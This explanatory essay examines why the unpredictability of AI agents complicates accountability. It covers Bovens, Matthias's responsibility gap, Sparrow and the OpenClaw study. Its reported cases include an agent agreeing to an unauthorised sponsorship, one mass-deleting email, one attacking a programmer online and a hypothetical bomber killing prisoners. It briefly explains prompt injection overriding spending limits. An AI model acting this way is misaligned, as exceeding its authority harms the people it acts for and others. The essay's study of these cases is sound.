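# Why the Unpredictability of AI Models Makes Accountability Difficult

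## What accountability requires and why AI models are hard to predict

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who may judge it and impose consequences. People hold officials, companies, doctors and drivers to account, usually on the assumption that they knew, or should have known, roughly what their actions would lead to. This assumption is harder to make with artificial intelligence (AI) models. Ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer, but an AI model's behaviour comes from training on data, and neither the companies that build these models nor the people who use them can always predict what they will do. Many now run as AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the world.

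In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos, Switzerland, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet there. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from that March, the agent spent the night looking up people connected with the event, texting them and negotiating while Heyneman slept. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it had also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

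The sums are modest, yet it is hard to say who owes whom an explanation. Heyneman presumably owes one to the organisers, since the promise was made on his behalf. Shortwave, the company behind the agent platform he used, may owe one to Heyneman. Its founder, Andrew Lee, has offered something like one. According to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, he said that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions, and he called agents "fundamentally hard to trust". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the report that the agent went against what Heyneman had told it. Whether the request was partly at fault depends on whether it contradicted itself, and settling that would take the full record of the night's exchanges. In *Acting with AI*, a proposal for how courts should handle harm by agents, Yao (2026) accordingly treats the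 log of prompts, messages and tool calls as the main evidence.

### What makes a relationship one of accountability

Scholars use the word "accountability" loosely. Kaba counted 113 different conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone, in a review cited in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026). These conceptions still share a common core, which the public administration scholar Mark Bovens summarised in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes accountability as a link between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes the account. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their actions, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

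Account-giving in this model has three phases. In the information phase, the actor reports what happened and gives reasons. In the debating phase, the forum questions the report and the conduct behind it. In the judgement phase, the forum approves or condemns, sometimes with a penalty. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or a finding by an ombudsman who has no power to punish but whose report lets a parliament put pressure on a minister. Transparency alone is not accountability under this definition, because a company could publish every log its agents produce and still face no one with the standing to question it.

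The Davos case shows how one act can create many such relationships. The organisers want to know whether Heyneman honours commitments, while a consumer regulator would care more about whether Shortwave had sensibly limited what its agent could promise. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same conduct by different criteria. A forum can also face too many candidates for the role of actor, which is known as the problem of many hands. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) expects AI to make this problem worse, because one system may combine other firms' data and software with the work of countless people, and because some of the "hands" are machines.

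### Responsibility, blame and liability

Accountability is different from blame. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when their connection to it makes praise or blame appropriate, and culpable when they deserve blame for a wrong. Answerability is weaker, since a person is answerable if someone can justifiably demand that they explain their reasons, whether or not those reasons are good. Legal liability concerns what a court can order, typically compensation. Liability for negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, while strict liability requires no proof of fault.

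Explanation, blame and liability do not always go together. The organisers could fairly ask Heyneman for an explanation, and he could give one that left nobody blaming him. Someone might still have to pay. On Yao's analysis, the developer or deployer could be liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, and part of that liability could shift back to a user who had knowingly granted blanket authority.

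Philosophers disagree about how closely accountability depends on responsibility. Lechterman describes one prominent view on which accountability requires responsibility, but a responsible person may not be fully accountable. For example, a victim of prolonged psychological trauma may be responsible for a crime, yet full blame would be unfair. Helen Nissenbaum, in her work on accountability in a computerised society, took the looser position that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or technical artefacts do. Institutions mostly act in line with Nissenbaum's view. As Bovens points out, a court can hold an organisation to account for a collective outcome without working out which officials were responsible. If that is right, the unpredictability of an AI model threatens blame more directly than accountability, because a company can be made to explain a result it did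 not foresee.

Whether it is fair to go further and blame someone depends on two conditions. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act might bring about. Much depends on what counts as suitable control and what the person should have known. Heyneman was asleep when the agent made its promise, but he chose to let it send messages overnight without checking with him. He did not know that it would agree to a sponsorship. Should he have known that it might agree to *something*? A software engineer who had seen agents overstep would probably answer differently from a first-time user. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets both conditions.

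### Why a standard has to exist first

Judging conduct means comparing it with a standard. An auditor checks the books against accounting rules, and an employer checks the work against a contract. Without a standard, the forum can listen to the actor's account but has no basis for accepting or rejecting it. This makes accountability normative, meaning that it concerns what the actor ought to have done as well as what happened.

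Lechterman derives two preconditions from this. The parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standards, and the party who owes the account must be able to give it. AI puts both in doubt. People can know all the facts and still disagree about standards, as in his example of a credit-rating algorithm. Suppose its designers meant to widen access to loans, and it does so with fewer defaults but treats some applicants unfairly. People who judge by intentions or results will approve of it, but people who judge by how each applicant fared may not. More accountability will not settle which of them is right. Lechterman concludes that accountability checks compliance with norms and cannot supply them where they are contested or still forming. Nor does it show that the norms are good, since officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are, in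 many respects, perfectly accountable.

Others draw the line less sharply. Olsen's description of accountability in *An Interactionist View of Accountability* includes "formulating and applying normative standards", which makes setting the standard part of the process. Bovens likewise observes that people reproduce norms, and adjust them where necessary, by holding one another to account. This idea has old precedent. Cranefield and Oren cite Day and Klein's contrast between the auditor of an ancient estate, who worked to clear rules, and the elected officials of Athens, who had to justify themselves to an assembly ten times a year even when citizens disagreed about what counted as good conduct.

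The two positions overlap. Lechterman grants that accounts help people find problems and refine standards, and that some wrongs are obvious enough to condemn before anyone has agreed on the details. But he denies that the procedure itself can determine which standard people should adopt. The Athenian case supports him, since the assembly could hear every explanation and still had to decide what it valued. People are still deciding which standards to apply to AI agents. Yao notes that recent Californian statutes reject an AI system's autonomy as a complete excuse but leave open how to divide responsibility between user and developer. He adds that ordinary language about the scope of an authorisation can be read either way in a case like Heyneman's, where a user permits broad outreach but has only meetings or a speaking slot in mind.

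### How a language model produces its output

The second precondition, being able to give an account at all, depends on how these systems work. At the centre of an agent like Heyneman's is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out at random values. In training, the developer's computers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the actual token, and shift the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and reinforce outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. They choose the data and the scoring, but no one needs to write a rule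 about sponsorship fees. The model's behaviour results from whichever weights do well in training.

To write a reply, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the probability of the highest-scoring token rises to about 87%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An early draw can therefore change all the text that follows.

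An agent runs this process in a loop. In Yao's description, it breaks a goal into subgoals, picks tools such as a web search or a messaging service, looks at the results and repeats. He gives the example of a user who asks a model to draft an email, then reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent told to book the cheapest flight to a conference, by contrast, may search, compare, enter the payment details and complete the purchase with no further human input. Each extra step is another point where the outcome can differ from what the user intended.

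### Four sources of unpredictability

How predictable a model is always depends on who is observing it. A developer with thousands of test records can anticipate things that a new user cannot, but expertise helps only to a point. The Star reported that when Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to organise her email, it began deleting messages by the thousand. Observers also fail to predict models for different reasons, which affect accountability in different ways.

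**Random sampling.** The same prompt can yield different replies because the software picks each token at random. This variation is called non-determinism. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) separates aleatory uncertainty, which comes from inherent randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little. People may not notice the aleatory kind, since more randomness worsened the study participants' predictions without making the system feel less predictable. Randomness does less damage to the epistemic condition than one might expect, because a deployer who knows that one negotiation in a thousand will end in an unauthorised promise knows enough to decide whether to run the thousand, even without knowing which one it will be.

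**Opacity.** Sometimes nobody can tell from a system's inner workings why it did what it did. Lechterman cites a sentencing tool whose criteria the American judges using it did not understand, at least partly because its method was proprietary. Disclosure does not always solve the problem. When the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Trained models are even harder to interpret because their weights are unlabelled, and what a given weight means may be, in Lechterman's words, "virtually unknowable". Interpretability researchers are working on this, but Yao judged in 2026 that their methods were still not reliable enough for courts to depend on. Opacity makes prediction harder because observers cannot infer future behaviour from the mechanism and have to rely on testing. It also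 hampers the information phase afterwards, when a forum asks for reasons and the developer can offer only a record of inputs and outputs.

**Sensitivity to details of the situation.** A model computes its next token from all the text in front of it, and small differences in that text can change the result. For an agent, the text includes much that the user never wrote. Each message from the Swiss businessman would have become part of the input for the model's next reply, so by the end of a long negotiation Heyneman's own request may have been a small fraction of the whole. Criminals exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read during a legitimate task. An expert explained in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that these instructions can override an order such as "Don't spend more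 than $25". A developer can test many situations without testing the one in which the agent goes wrong.

**Change through memory or further learning.** Some agents keep notes between sessions, so their past actions affect what they do later. Yao gives the example of OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents that wake on a schedule, retain their memory and send messages across several platforms. Developers also retrain and replace the models that agents run on. Kyle Wild, a Berkeley engineer who lets an agent pay his parking tickets, told the New York Times that an opinion formed about AI in June might be wrong by August. Test results therefore go out of date, and a user who trusts an agent because it behaved well in the past may now be using a somewhat different system.

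Real agents usually combine all of these, but each can occur without the rest. The rule $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$, which turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next, involves no randomness, hidden parts or learning. Yet if one sequence starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000000001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about thirty-five steps they no longer resemble each other. Anyone who knows the starting value only to nine decimal places cannot predict the fortieth number, although the rule and the exact starting value determine it completely. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but a casino can count on close to 1,000 sixes in 6,000 throws. A pocket calculator is opaque to almost everyone who uses it, but this causes no trouble. A thermostat that adapts to a household by a simple published rule may behave quite differently next winter.

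A remedy for one source of unpredictability can leave the others untouched. A deployer who sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the top-scoring token, removes almost all the randomness, though rounding differences between runs on parallel hardware can still change a close choice. But the model remains just as opaque and just as sensitive to a stray sentence in an email. Even when nobody can predict an agent's exact sentences, it may still make certain kinds of mistake at a steady rate. Lawyers dispute whether foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for liability.

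### Closed and open settings

How much these sources matter depends on where the system runs. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, distinguish closed systems, which one party designs centrally, from open ones, where Cranefield and Oren say each participant has to interpret norms and expectations for itself. A warehouse is a closed setting if its owner chose every robot, wrote the traffic rules and trained the staff. The owner can list and test most of the situations that will arise, and after a collision there is a rulebook to judge by and an obvious person to ask. No one designed an open setting as a whole, and an agent there meets people and systems its makers did not anticipate. Inboxes, shops and the wider web are open settings, and agents now enter them in large numbers. Meta's personal agent, Muse, quickly became the most downloaded product in Apple's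 App Store after its release in 2026, CBS News reported. Heyneman's agent was negotiating in an open setting. Shortwave had not chosen the businessman or written the sponsorship terms, and the two sides had no agreed rule on whether an agent's commitments bound the man it was working for.

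## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

One reading of the Davos case is that nobody deserves blame for it. The agent went against Heyneman's instructions, and Shortwave could not have known whom the agent would write to or what the other side would propose. If neither had enough control over the promise, it seems unfair to blame either. This argument goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which gave the problem its name. Matthias was writing about elevators, planetary rovers and robot dogs, long before language models could act as agents. Later writers still tend to start from his argument, whether to extend it or to refute it.

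### Matthias's argument

The argument can be set out as five claims:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a specification, such as an operating manual, which sets out how the machine behaves in normal use.
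3. No specification fixes what a learning machine will do, because its surroundings go on shaping its behaviour after it leaves the factory.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over some of the things the machine does.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If all five are true, there will be more and more harms for which nobody can justly take the blame.

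A candle shows how a specification divides responsibility. Candles rarely come with a manual, but everyone knows how they behave. Someone who burns down their house while using one in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. He describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the technician loses the rover in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. He then imagines a rover that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. When this rover drives into a hole, the operator has given no command.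 The programmer can say that the method was sound, that the code was correct, and that the rover collected the misleading data itself, on Mars.

The second loss may be more troubling than the first because it may leave a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the philosophical debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under leading theories and how much people firmly intuit there should be. A storm that flattens a house leaves no gap, because no reasonable person expects anyone to be responsible. Da Silva also reports a test proposed by the philosopher Himmelreich, under which there is a gap when something with at least minimal agency does a thing for which no one is responsible, but for which a human who did the same would be. The sandstorm case fails this test because the driver was human and had an excuse. The self-steering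 rover may pass it, since a human at the wheel who drove into a visible hole would be expected to explain why.

### The elevator

Matthias's best-known example is an office tower whose elevators are controlled by software that learns. Suppose the tower has ninety floors and sixteen elevators, and hosts a week-long conference on the 34th floor. Good control software will learn to keep idle cars waiting on that floor, and to stop when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so some of its trials will turn out badly. Matthias concludes that this kind of learning requires errors, which engineers had traditionally treated as defects that a competent programmer would remove.

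Now the software leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a financially costly meeting. The building's operator gave no order that caused the delay. The manufacturer points out that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer may even have a mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually approach the best achievable average, but the proof does not predict what a particular car will do on a given afternoon. Matthias argues that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this wait, since it could neither predict nor prevent it.

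This argument is persuasive about that one wait, but less so about half-hour waits in general. An engineer could add a fixed rule that overrides the learned software and sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes. The elevator would still be unpredictable within that limit, but the manual could state the limit, and a longer wait would then be the manufacturer's failure, like the exploding candle. The argument is therefore weaker when someone can put a useful limit on the machine. This is easy with elevators but much harder with medical diagnoses or written advice, where no simple rule separates the bad outputs from the good ones.

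Matthias considers the reply that makers can at least predict their machines statistically, for example that 97% of elevators will run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses such figures in a footnote as no useful answer to the question of responsibility, because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. He is right that the executive cannot learn from a percentage whom to complain to. But the owner of the building knows the risk she is accepting when she installs the system, and she can be responsible for accepting it. The same is true of a deployer who knows how often an agent's negotiations go wrong.

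Matthias's own example of lung cancer software makes the dismissal look too quick. The software examines biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but it therefore raises more false alarms, which can cause patients serious distress and expense. Matthias excuses the programmer because this was the better trade-off and the limitations were clear beforehand. This excuse differs from the elevator maker's, because the programmer foresaw the rate of false alarms and had a good reason for accepting it. If the reason had been bad, such as wanting to save a week's work, most people would blame him, even though he could not have named any patient who would suffer.

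In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the elevator's maker may be responsible for *selling* such a machine if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. It is different, because the sale is an earlier act over which the maker had ordinary control. But the concession narrows his conclusion considerably. A building owner who reads that the elevator will occasionally strand somebody, and installs it anyway, is in much the same position as a person who lights a candle. The warning therefore does part of what Matthias thought manuals could no longer do. His conclusion now applies only to the machine's particular act, and leaves people responsible for decisions to build it, sell it, switch it on or leave it unattended.

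He defends leaving machines unattended by arguing that supervision is often impossible. The machine may have information that the human lacks, or it may act too fast, as with software running sixteen elevators at once. The cancer software exists because there is no expert to check it. These are good reasons in such cases, but they do not apply to Heyneman, because a request to approve a 24,000-franc sponsorship could have waited until he woke up.

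### Does the argument fit current models?

The machines in Matthias's examples learn while they work, but most language models do not. The developer fixes the weights when training ends and serves them to every user until the next version replaces them, so the claim that a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory is not literally true of these models. A developer can test the same weights it is about to release, and can later rerun them on the logged text of a conversation that went wrong. The elevator company could do neither once its product had begun to adapt.

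Recent writers still apply the argument. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which is about people who turn to language models for advice, lists statelessness among the features that cause the gap, meaning that the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Matthias had almost the opposite worry, since his machines caused trouble by remembering. The paper's case actually depends on opacity and the problem of many hands. No team involved controls a particular answer, so each can point to the system's complexity and play down its own share of the responsibility.

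Matthias had already called neural networks black boxes, and he worried more that nobody can see what a network has failed to learn. This is true whether or not the network's weights change. An agent's surroundings also still shape what it does, through the text it reads and the notes it keeps. For example, the open-source personal agent OpenClaw can rewrite its SOUL.md file as it runs. Two copies with identical weights may behave quite differently after a month with different owners, much as two identical elevators would in different buildings.

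The argument still partly applies, because no specification lists what an agent will do in an open setting and nobody can predict its particular acts. But the people around the agent keep more control than the elevator company had, so it is less obvious that nobody has enough control to be held responsible. An owner can read a memory file, delete a line or lock it. A deployer decides which tools the agent can reach and which actions need a human's approval.

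Matthias required only sufficient control for responsibility, not complete control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) overlooks this distinction when it applies his argument to today's agents. It attributes responsibility gaps to a lack of control, and observes that users, developers, deployers and third parties all "lack complete control" of what an agent does. They do, but drivers also lack complete control of their cars, and people still blame them for crashes.

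### An attempt at a proof

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to establish mathematically where control runs out. They model groups of humans and AI agents that act together, and lay down four requirements for any scheme that divides responsibility among individuals:

- **Attributability:** a party bears responsibility only if it contributed causally to the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** no party bears more responsibility than its ability to predict the outcome allows.
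- **Non-vacuity:** for every type of outcome, at least one party bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the whole.

They prove, under certain assumptions about how the agents choose actions, that no such scheme can meet all four once every agent's autonomy is above a threshold and the humans and agents influence one another in a loop. Autonomy here is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The threshold is $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of parties in the smallest loop.

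A simplified calculation shows where a threshold of this kind comes from. Suppose that autonomy is $A$ and that each party can foresee, and so can bear, a share of at most $1 - A$. Then the shares of all $n$ parties cannot reach the whole when

$$n(1 - A) < 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad A > 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With three parties and an autonomy of 0.8, each party can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 that no one bears.

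The proof shows that the four requirements conflict, but not which one to give up. Completeness looks the most doubtful, because people often leave part of a loss unassigned without feeling that anything is wrong, as with Matthias's technician in the sandstorm. Strict liability gives up the foreseeability bound instead. Tibebu and Shemtaga also limit their result to a fixed level of autonomy and to schemes that deal with individuals separately. They mention joint and several liability, under which a court can hold several defendants liable together for one indivisible harm. A deployer can also lower an agent's autonomy, perhaps below the threshold, by making it ask for approval more often. Their tests on 3,000 simulated groups agree with the theorem, but the groups come from the same model, so the tests check the algebra and provide little evidence about real organisations.

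### Sparrow's killer robots

Matthias left society with a choice between giving up learning machines and living with the responsibility gap, and he thought the first unrealistic. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argues for giving up one kind of machine, autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not mistaken its target or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

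Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers. They are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer is a more natural candidate, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. But unlike a shell, a truly autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and at some point the officer would be punished for decisions he did not make.

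Sparrow holds that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that people would take seriously. A robot that could suffer in this way would have moral claims. Its destruction would matter as a soldier's death does, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them, but not mature enough to answer fully for what they do.

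Sparrow then argues that someone must be responsible for each death in war, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and because their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. If an autonomous weapon killed someone, either no one would answer for the death or an officer would be punished unfairly, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem at first, but he expects armies to drop the requirement eventually because of the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links.

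Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that nobody can reliably predict it, the comparison with artillery may be close enough, in which case the commander stays responsible. He thought this was true of the weapons that existed in 2007. His argument that no one can fairly be held responsible applies only when a machine acts on its own reasons in some stronger sense, which he does not claim to define. Unpredictability alone is therefore not enough, and anyone applying his argument to Heyneman's agent has to show that it chose to accept the sponsorship in a way that a stray shell does not choose where to land.

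The principle about war is also hard to apply elsewhere. A dead soldier's family may be owed someone to hold responsible, but an executive who misses a meeting may be satisfied with compensation. Even in war, some philosophers who accept Sparrow's principle reject his conclusion. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for the robots in advance, as a "blank check", and Kiener proposes that people can take responsibility after the harm has happened.

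### Gaps worth having

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Sparrow's. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something that matters and no reasoning removes the loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may choose well and still feel for years that she failed the other patient. Danaher thinks people cope with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, by handing them to someone else, or by deciding and bearing the guilt. Handing them over is appealing, but it usually moves the burden onto another person, as when Facebook employs moderators to look at traumatic material so that other users do not have to. Today's machines presumably feel no such distress, so delegating a tragic choice to one could spare everybody, provided that people then accept the responsibility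 gap and do not look for a human to blame.

The obvious objection is that somebody still decided to use the machine. Danaher discusses Di Nucci's version of it, illustrated with hospital managers who let software divide up a budget. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided it themselves, so, according to the objection, they should also be responsible when the software does it. Danaher replies that delegating is a separate act, which may be blameless even if dividing the budget would not be. For example, two farmers who take a quarrel over a field to an arbitrator can be right to do so whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that people already tend to blame one another too much for tragic choices, so some of the responsibility that disappears was not worth keeping.

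Danaher sees that companies could abuse this view. Critics have accused Facebook of using the complexity of its advertising algorithms as an excuse after the algorithms helped advertisers place antisemitic ads. Danaher answers that organisations should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm.

The argument is narrower than its title may suggest, because it covers only tragic choices. Accepting a sponsorship that a client has ruled out is not one, because there was a right answer and the agent missed it. Danaher also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and takes the competing values into account. Unpredictability is therefore a reason against welcoming a responsibility gap. The hospital managers can leave a hard decision to software in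 good conscience only if they know fairly well how it tends to decide.

Simpson and Müller make a more general case for tolerance, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if its makers keep the risk of failure as low as technologically feasible and protect each person exposed to it as well as the public as a whole. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that this argument comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is over whether anyone knows what it means for AI.

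### What kind of responsibility is missing

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and uses "responsible" both for deserving blame and for owing an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | How AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Harm becomes harder to predict and prevent, so more people have a real excuse |
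| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why an opaque system reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain decisions to a forum | Discretion moves from officials to programmers and private contractors |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers and managers think only about a product's technical benefits |

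Unpredictability mainly threatens culpability. The moral accountability gap, which is close to what other writers call a lack of answerability, comes more from opacity. A doctor may be unable to explain a system's result to her patient even if that result is perfectly repeatable. Public accountability can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. Virginia Eubanks found that private contractors running welfare systems for American states were unable or unwilling to explain the systems' mistakes. A simple, predictable program under a confidentiality agreement would have had the same effect. Active responsibility concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Unpredictability arguably adds to these duties, because someone who cannot tell what a machine will do has more reason to test it, watch it and limit what it can access.

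Culpability gaps also arise without learning machines. In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. According to Da Silva, the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore call Matthias a fatalist who mistook an old problem of large organisations for a new and insoluble one.

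Da Silva thinks that using one name for all four invites confusion, because a remedy for one may not fix another. Rules that make AI explainable could restore public accountability but still leave a victim with nobody to blame. This seems right, and it weakens sweeping versions of the view, because even if nobody is to blame for the executive's wait, somebody may still have to explain it.

### Arrangements that swallow accountability

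Some writers make the larger claim that accountability itself can become impossible. This claim comes partly from the economist Dan Davies, who describes in *The Unaccountability Machine* how large systems form "accountability sinks", which absorb the consequences of a decision so that nobody has to answer for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. When a guest arrives and her room is not ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but cannot bring back the cleaners, and no complaint will ever reach the executive. According to Davies, a sink works by breaking the link between the people a decision affects and the system that made it.

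The hotel case differs from Matthias's elevator because someone at the hotel had enough control to be responsible, and the only obstacle is that the organisation keeps others from reaching that person. Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", which states that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Under this law, the executive is accountable rather than the clerk.

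Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, build on Davies with the idea of "constitutive AI unaccountability", in which people, systems and institutions are arranged so that no available actor can explain, submit to judgement and face consequences. They argue that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", whereas most research treats such failures as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

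The study had three stages. A database search returned 472 publications, which screening and the tracing of citations turned into 15 papers for close analysis. The team then reanalysed 27 interviews that it had conducted for a broader project on AI accountability, 13 with technical professionals, seven with legal ones and seven with people working on AI's social side. From these they derived 20 conditions in nine categories:

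- **Structural:** many actors share the responsibility; the actor at the centre cannot be punished; the rules are unclear or nobody knows them.
- **Technological:** people cannot understand or trace the system's decisions; the system lacks the capacities that moral responsibility needs; it works too fast, or changes too much, for oversight to keep up.
- **Normative:** people shift blame onto others or onto the machine; they describe AI as beyond human control; commercial pressure pushes accountability aside.

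The categories also reinforce one another. For instance, commercial secrecy makes systems more opaque, and opacity makes them harder to supervise. Two conditions came up in the interviews but in none of the 15 papers. The first is that nobody can punish an AI system, which some interviewees said without giving a reason. The second is that people who build AI often do not know which standards apply to them, which is among the easier conditions to fix through measures such as training.

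Nguyen and colleagues turned each of the 20 conditions into a diagnostic question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its public documentation, a security analysis and a report of an incident in which an agent attacked a volunteer programmer online. They found 17 of the conditions. For example, the software has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, its licence disclaims liability, and SOUL.md can drift over time. The three they did not detect were uncritical deference to the machine, claims that the system is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

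The twenty questions are useful as a checklist, but a score of seventeen does not measure how unaccountable a system is, because several questions would get the same answer for almost any software. These include whether the system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand and learn from consequences. A spam filter fails all three, and nobody thinks this makes accountability impossible. The team also says that OpenClaw is the most autonomous agent with public documentation, so we can probably infer little about ordinary products from its score.

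The phrase "regardless of effort" also needs care, because Nguyen and colleagues qualify it by writing that no effort succeeds "within a persisting configuration". That makes the claim nearly true by definition. If nobody in an arrangement can answer, and nobody may change the arrangement, then nobody will answer. They also place the conditions on a scale. Existing measures can solve the problems at one end, such as a company's failure to say which employee is in charge. Most conditions lie in the middle, where the remedy would be new rules or different incentives, and those who profit from the present ones will resist. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse.

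But although the machine cannot be held to account at that end, it does not follow that no human can be. The study's own analogy suggests this, since it compares being accountable to being a company director, a status that institutions confer. People become directors through rules that create the position, not through expertise, and rules could also create a position for a person who answers for an agent. The study concedes that governance could assign liability to humans regardless of fault, or keep such agents out of certain uses, although it describes this as relocating or containing the problem. Moving liability to a human may still be most of what matters to a victim who wants an explanation and some money.

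The practical version of their claim is much stronger. Arrangements persist because changing them requires giving something up and because some people benefit from them. OpenClaw's maintainers could ship the memory file locked by default, an operator could read what the agent writes before it publishes anything, and the websites it uses could require every agent's account to name a human. If Davies's rule is right, each is accountable to the extent that they could have made the change. The executive on the 34th floor can likewise ask who decided not to limit how long the elevator could keep a person waiting.

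## The view that the people involved remain responsible

Shortwave chose to release its agent platform, and Heyneman chose to leave an agent running while he slept. The simplest reply to Matthias is that someone who makes such a choice, knowing that the system may do harm in ways they cannot predict, is responsible for taking that risk.

The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) defends this reply with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, and he did not know when he set off that it was coming. But he knew he might have one, could weigh that risk against his wish to drive, and drove anyway. The chapter concludes that he is responsible for the injury, whether or not anyone punishes him. By the same reasoning, the owner of a self-driving car is responsible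 if it hits a cyclist. She cannot predict which accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited, and she knows or should know that cars sometimes hit cyclists.

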